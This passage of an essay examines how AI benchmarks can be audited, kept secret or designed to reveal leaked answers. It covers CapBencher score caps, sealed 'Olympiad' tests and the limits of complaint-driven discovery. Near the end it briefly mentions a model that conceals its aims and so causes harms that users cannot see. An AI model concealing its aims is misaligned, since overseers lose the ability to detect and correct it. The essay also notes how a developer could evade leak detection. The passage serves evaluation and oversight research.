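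An outside auditor can check things that no scoring rule controls, such as whether a developer tested the version it released, and can also check the benchmark itself. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without a public audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on the problems that pass the audit.

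Audits have found serious flaws, but often late. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it only in February 2026, and companies quoted its scores in the meantime. It is less clear whether the prospect of an audit deters gaming, which probably depends on how often auditors look and what happens to those they catch.

Some benchmarks can be designed to reveal when their answers have leaked. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) caps the score a model can be expected to reach honestly. For example, a test writer can give each question two equally good answers and randomly mark one as correct. A model that has not seen the key should get about half of the questions right. If it scores 65 or more out of 100, the answers have almost certainly leaked, because luck alone would produce such a score less than once in 500 tests. The method will not detect a developer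 that uses leaked answers but keeps its model's score below the cap. It is also hard to apply to refusal tests, where the right response to every harmful request is the same.

### Can anyone check a secret test?

Keeping a test secret hides its mistakes as well as its questions. Epoch AI keeps the problems in FrontierMath, its difficult mathematics benchmark, hidden. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after OpenAI had announced its own score. A later internal review found errors in some of the problems, which outsiders had no chance to find.

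Public tests are easier to correct than private ones, which only the organisation that owns them can check. Researchers who corrected GSM8K found that its errors had hidden a large difference between two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original test, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

Private evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. Scale AI runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with secret questions, but it also sells training data to AI developers. Its training data could resemble its test questions, which would favour its customers even if nobody intended it.

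*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules secret but publishing an account of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. The paper's model is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its questions are secret, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The paper also cites the face-recognition tests run by NIST, an American government agency, which keeps its images secret but publishes detailed results, including differences between demographic groups.

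Cruz and Aji suggest making the secrecy temporary. In their proposed "LLM Olympiad", developers would know the rules in advance but not the questions, or even the kinds of task. The organisers would seal the questions and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Developers would submit a final version of their model, and the organisers would run every model in the same way. Afterwards they would release the questions, scoring code and test software.

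Publishing the questions after the exam seems better than keeping them secret permanently, because outsiders could eventually find bad questions and recalculate the results. But the fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the questions, not that they were good. Published questions also can't be reused, so each new exam needs new ones. That would be expensive for a test of dangerous knowledge, whose questions might also be too hazardous to release.

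### Can developers guess what is in it?

A developer can learn what a secret test contains if the model being tested runs on its own computers, because the evaluator has to send the model every question in full and the developer can record them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, whose candidates remember only some of the questions. The organisers of a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argue that contamination is impossible if nobody releases the test and its owners keep renewing it. That is true only if the questions also stay secret while the test is running.

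Evaluators can use each question once, or refuse to rank a model whose developer may have already seen the questions, as SEAL does. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* describes a method in which the model processes encrypted questions. This could hide the questions from the developer, but computing on encrypted data is slow, especially for large models.

It is harder to stop a developer from guessing the kinds of task in a test, and in Truong and colleagues' game a secret draw helps because the developer is unsure which kinds to expect. Publishing the test's design, as recommended, can reduce that uncertainty. If the published design lists four kinds of harm, the developer learns that it can ignore the rest. An evaluator could instead publish a broad aim, such as covering every harm named in a certain law, and explain how it draws tasks without listing the ones it holds. Outsiders would then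 have to wait until after the test to check whether the coverage was as broad as the aim.

Developers will still learn from experience which harms the tests cover. The main response is to keep adding new kinds of task, so that a company that correctly guessed last year's test will be partly wrong about this year's.

### What about harms that nobody has thought of?

A secret draw can encourage a developer to work on tasks unknown to the evaluator, but not on tasks unknown to both. If such tasks make up a tenth of what matters, the distance between the developer's beliefs and the true weights is at least 0.1, however well the evaluator designs the draw. This problem does not arise in the calculation of how fast a test leaks, because that calculation assumes the developer knows every task.

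Truong and colleagues reply that the evaluator can discover the missing tasks over time. They assume that the evaluator is more likely to find larger gaps, and they justify this with a simple model of complaints in which users come across tasks at random and are more likely to report worse failures.

This is plausible for common, visible failures such as bad medical advice. It does not work for harms that users cannot see, such as those from a model that conceals its aims, or for disasters, where the first report would come too late. Evaluators have to search for those deliberately, for example by paying outside experts to look for new kinds of failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found very few benchmarks that do this.

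The search may also get harder. Wang and Huang assume, but do not show, that the share of a system's behaviour that a test can assess stays the same or falls as the system becomes more capable, because more capable systems produce longer and more complicated work and a test of fixed size captures less of it. If they are right, an evaluator would have to discover new tasks at a growing rate to keep coverage from shrinking. However, evaluators can also use more capable AI to search for failures.
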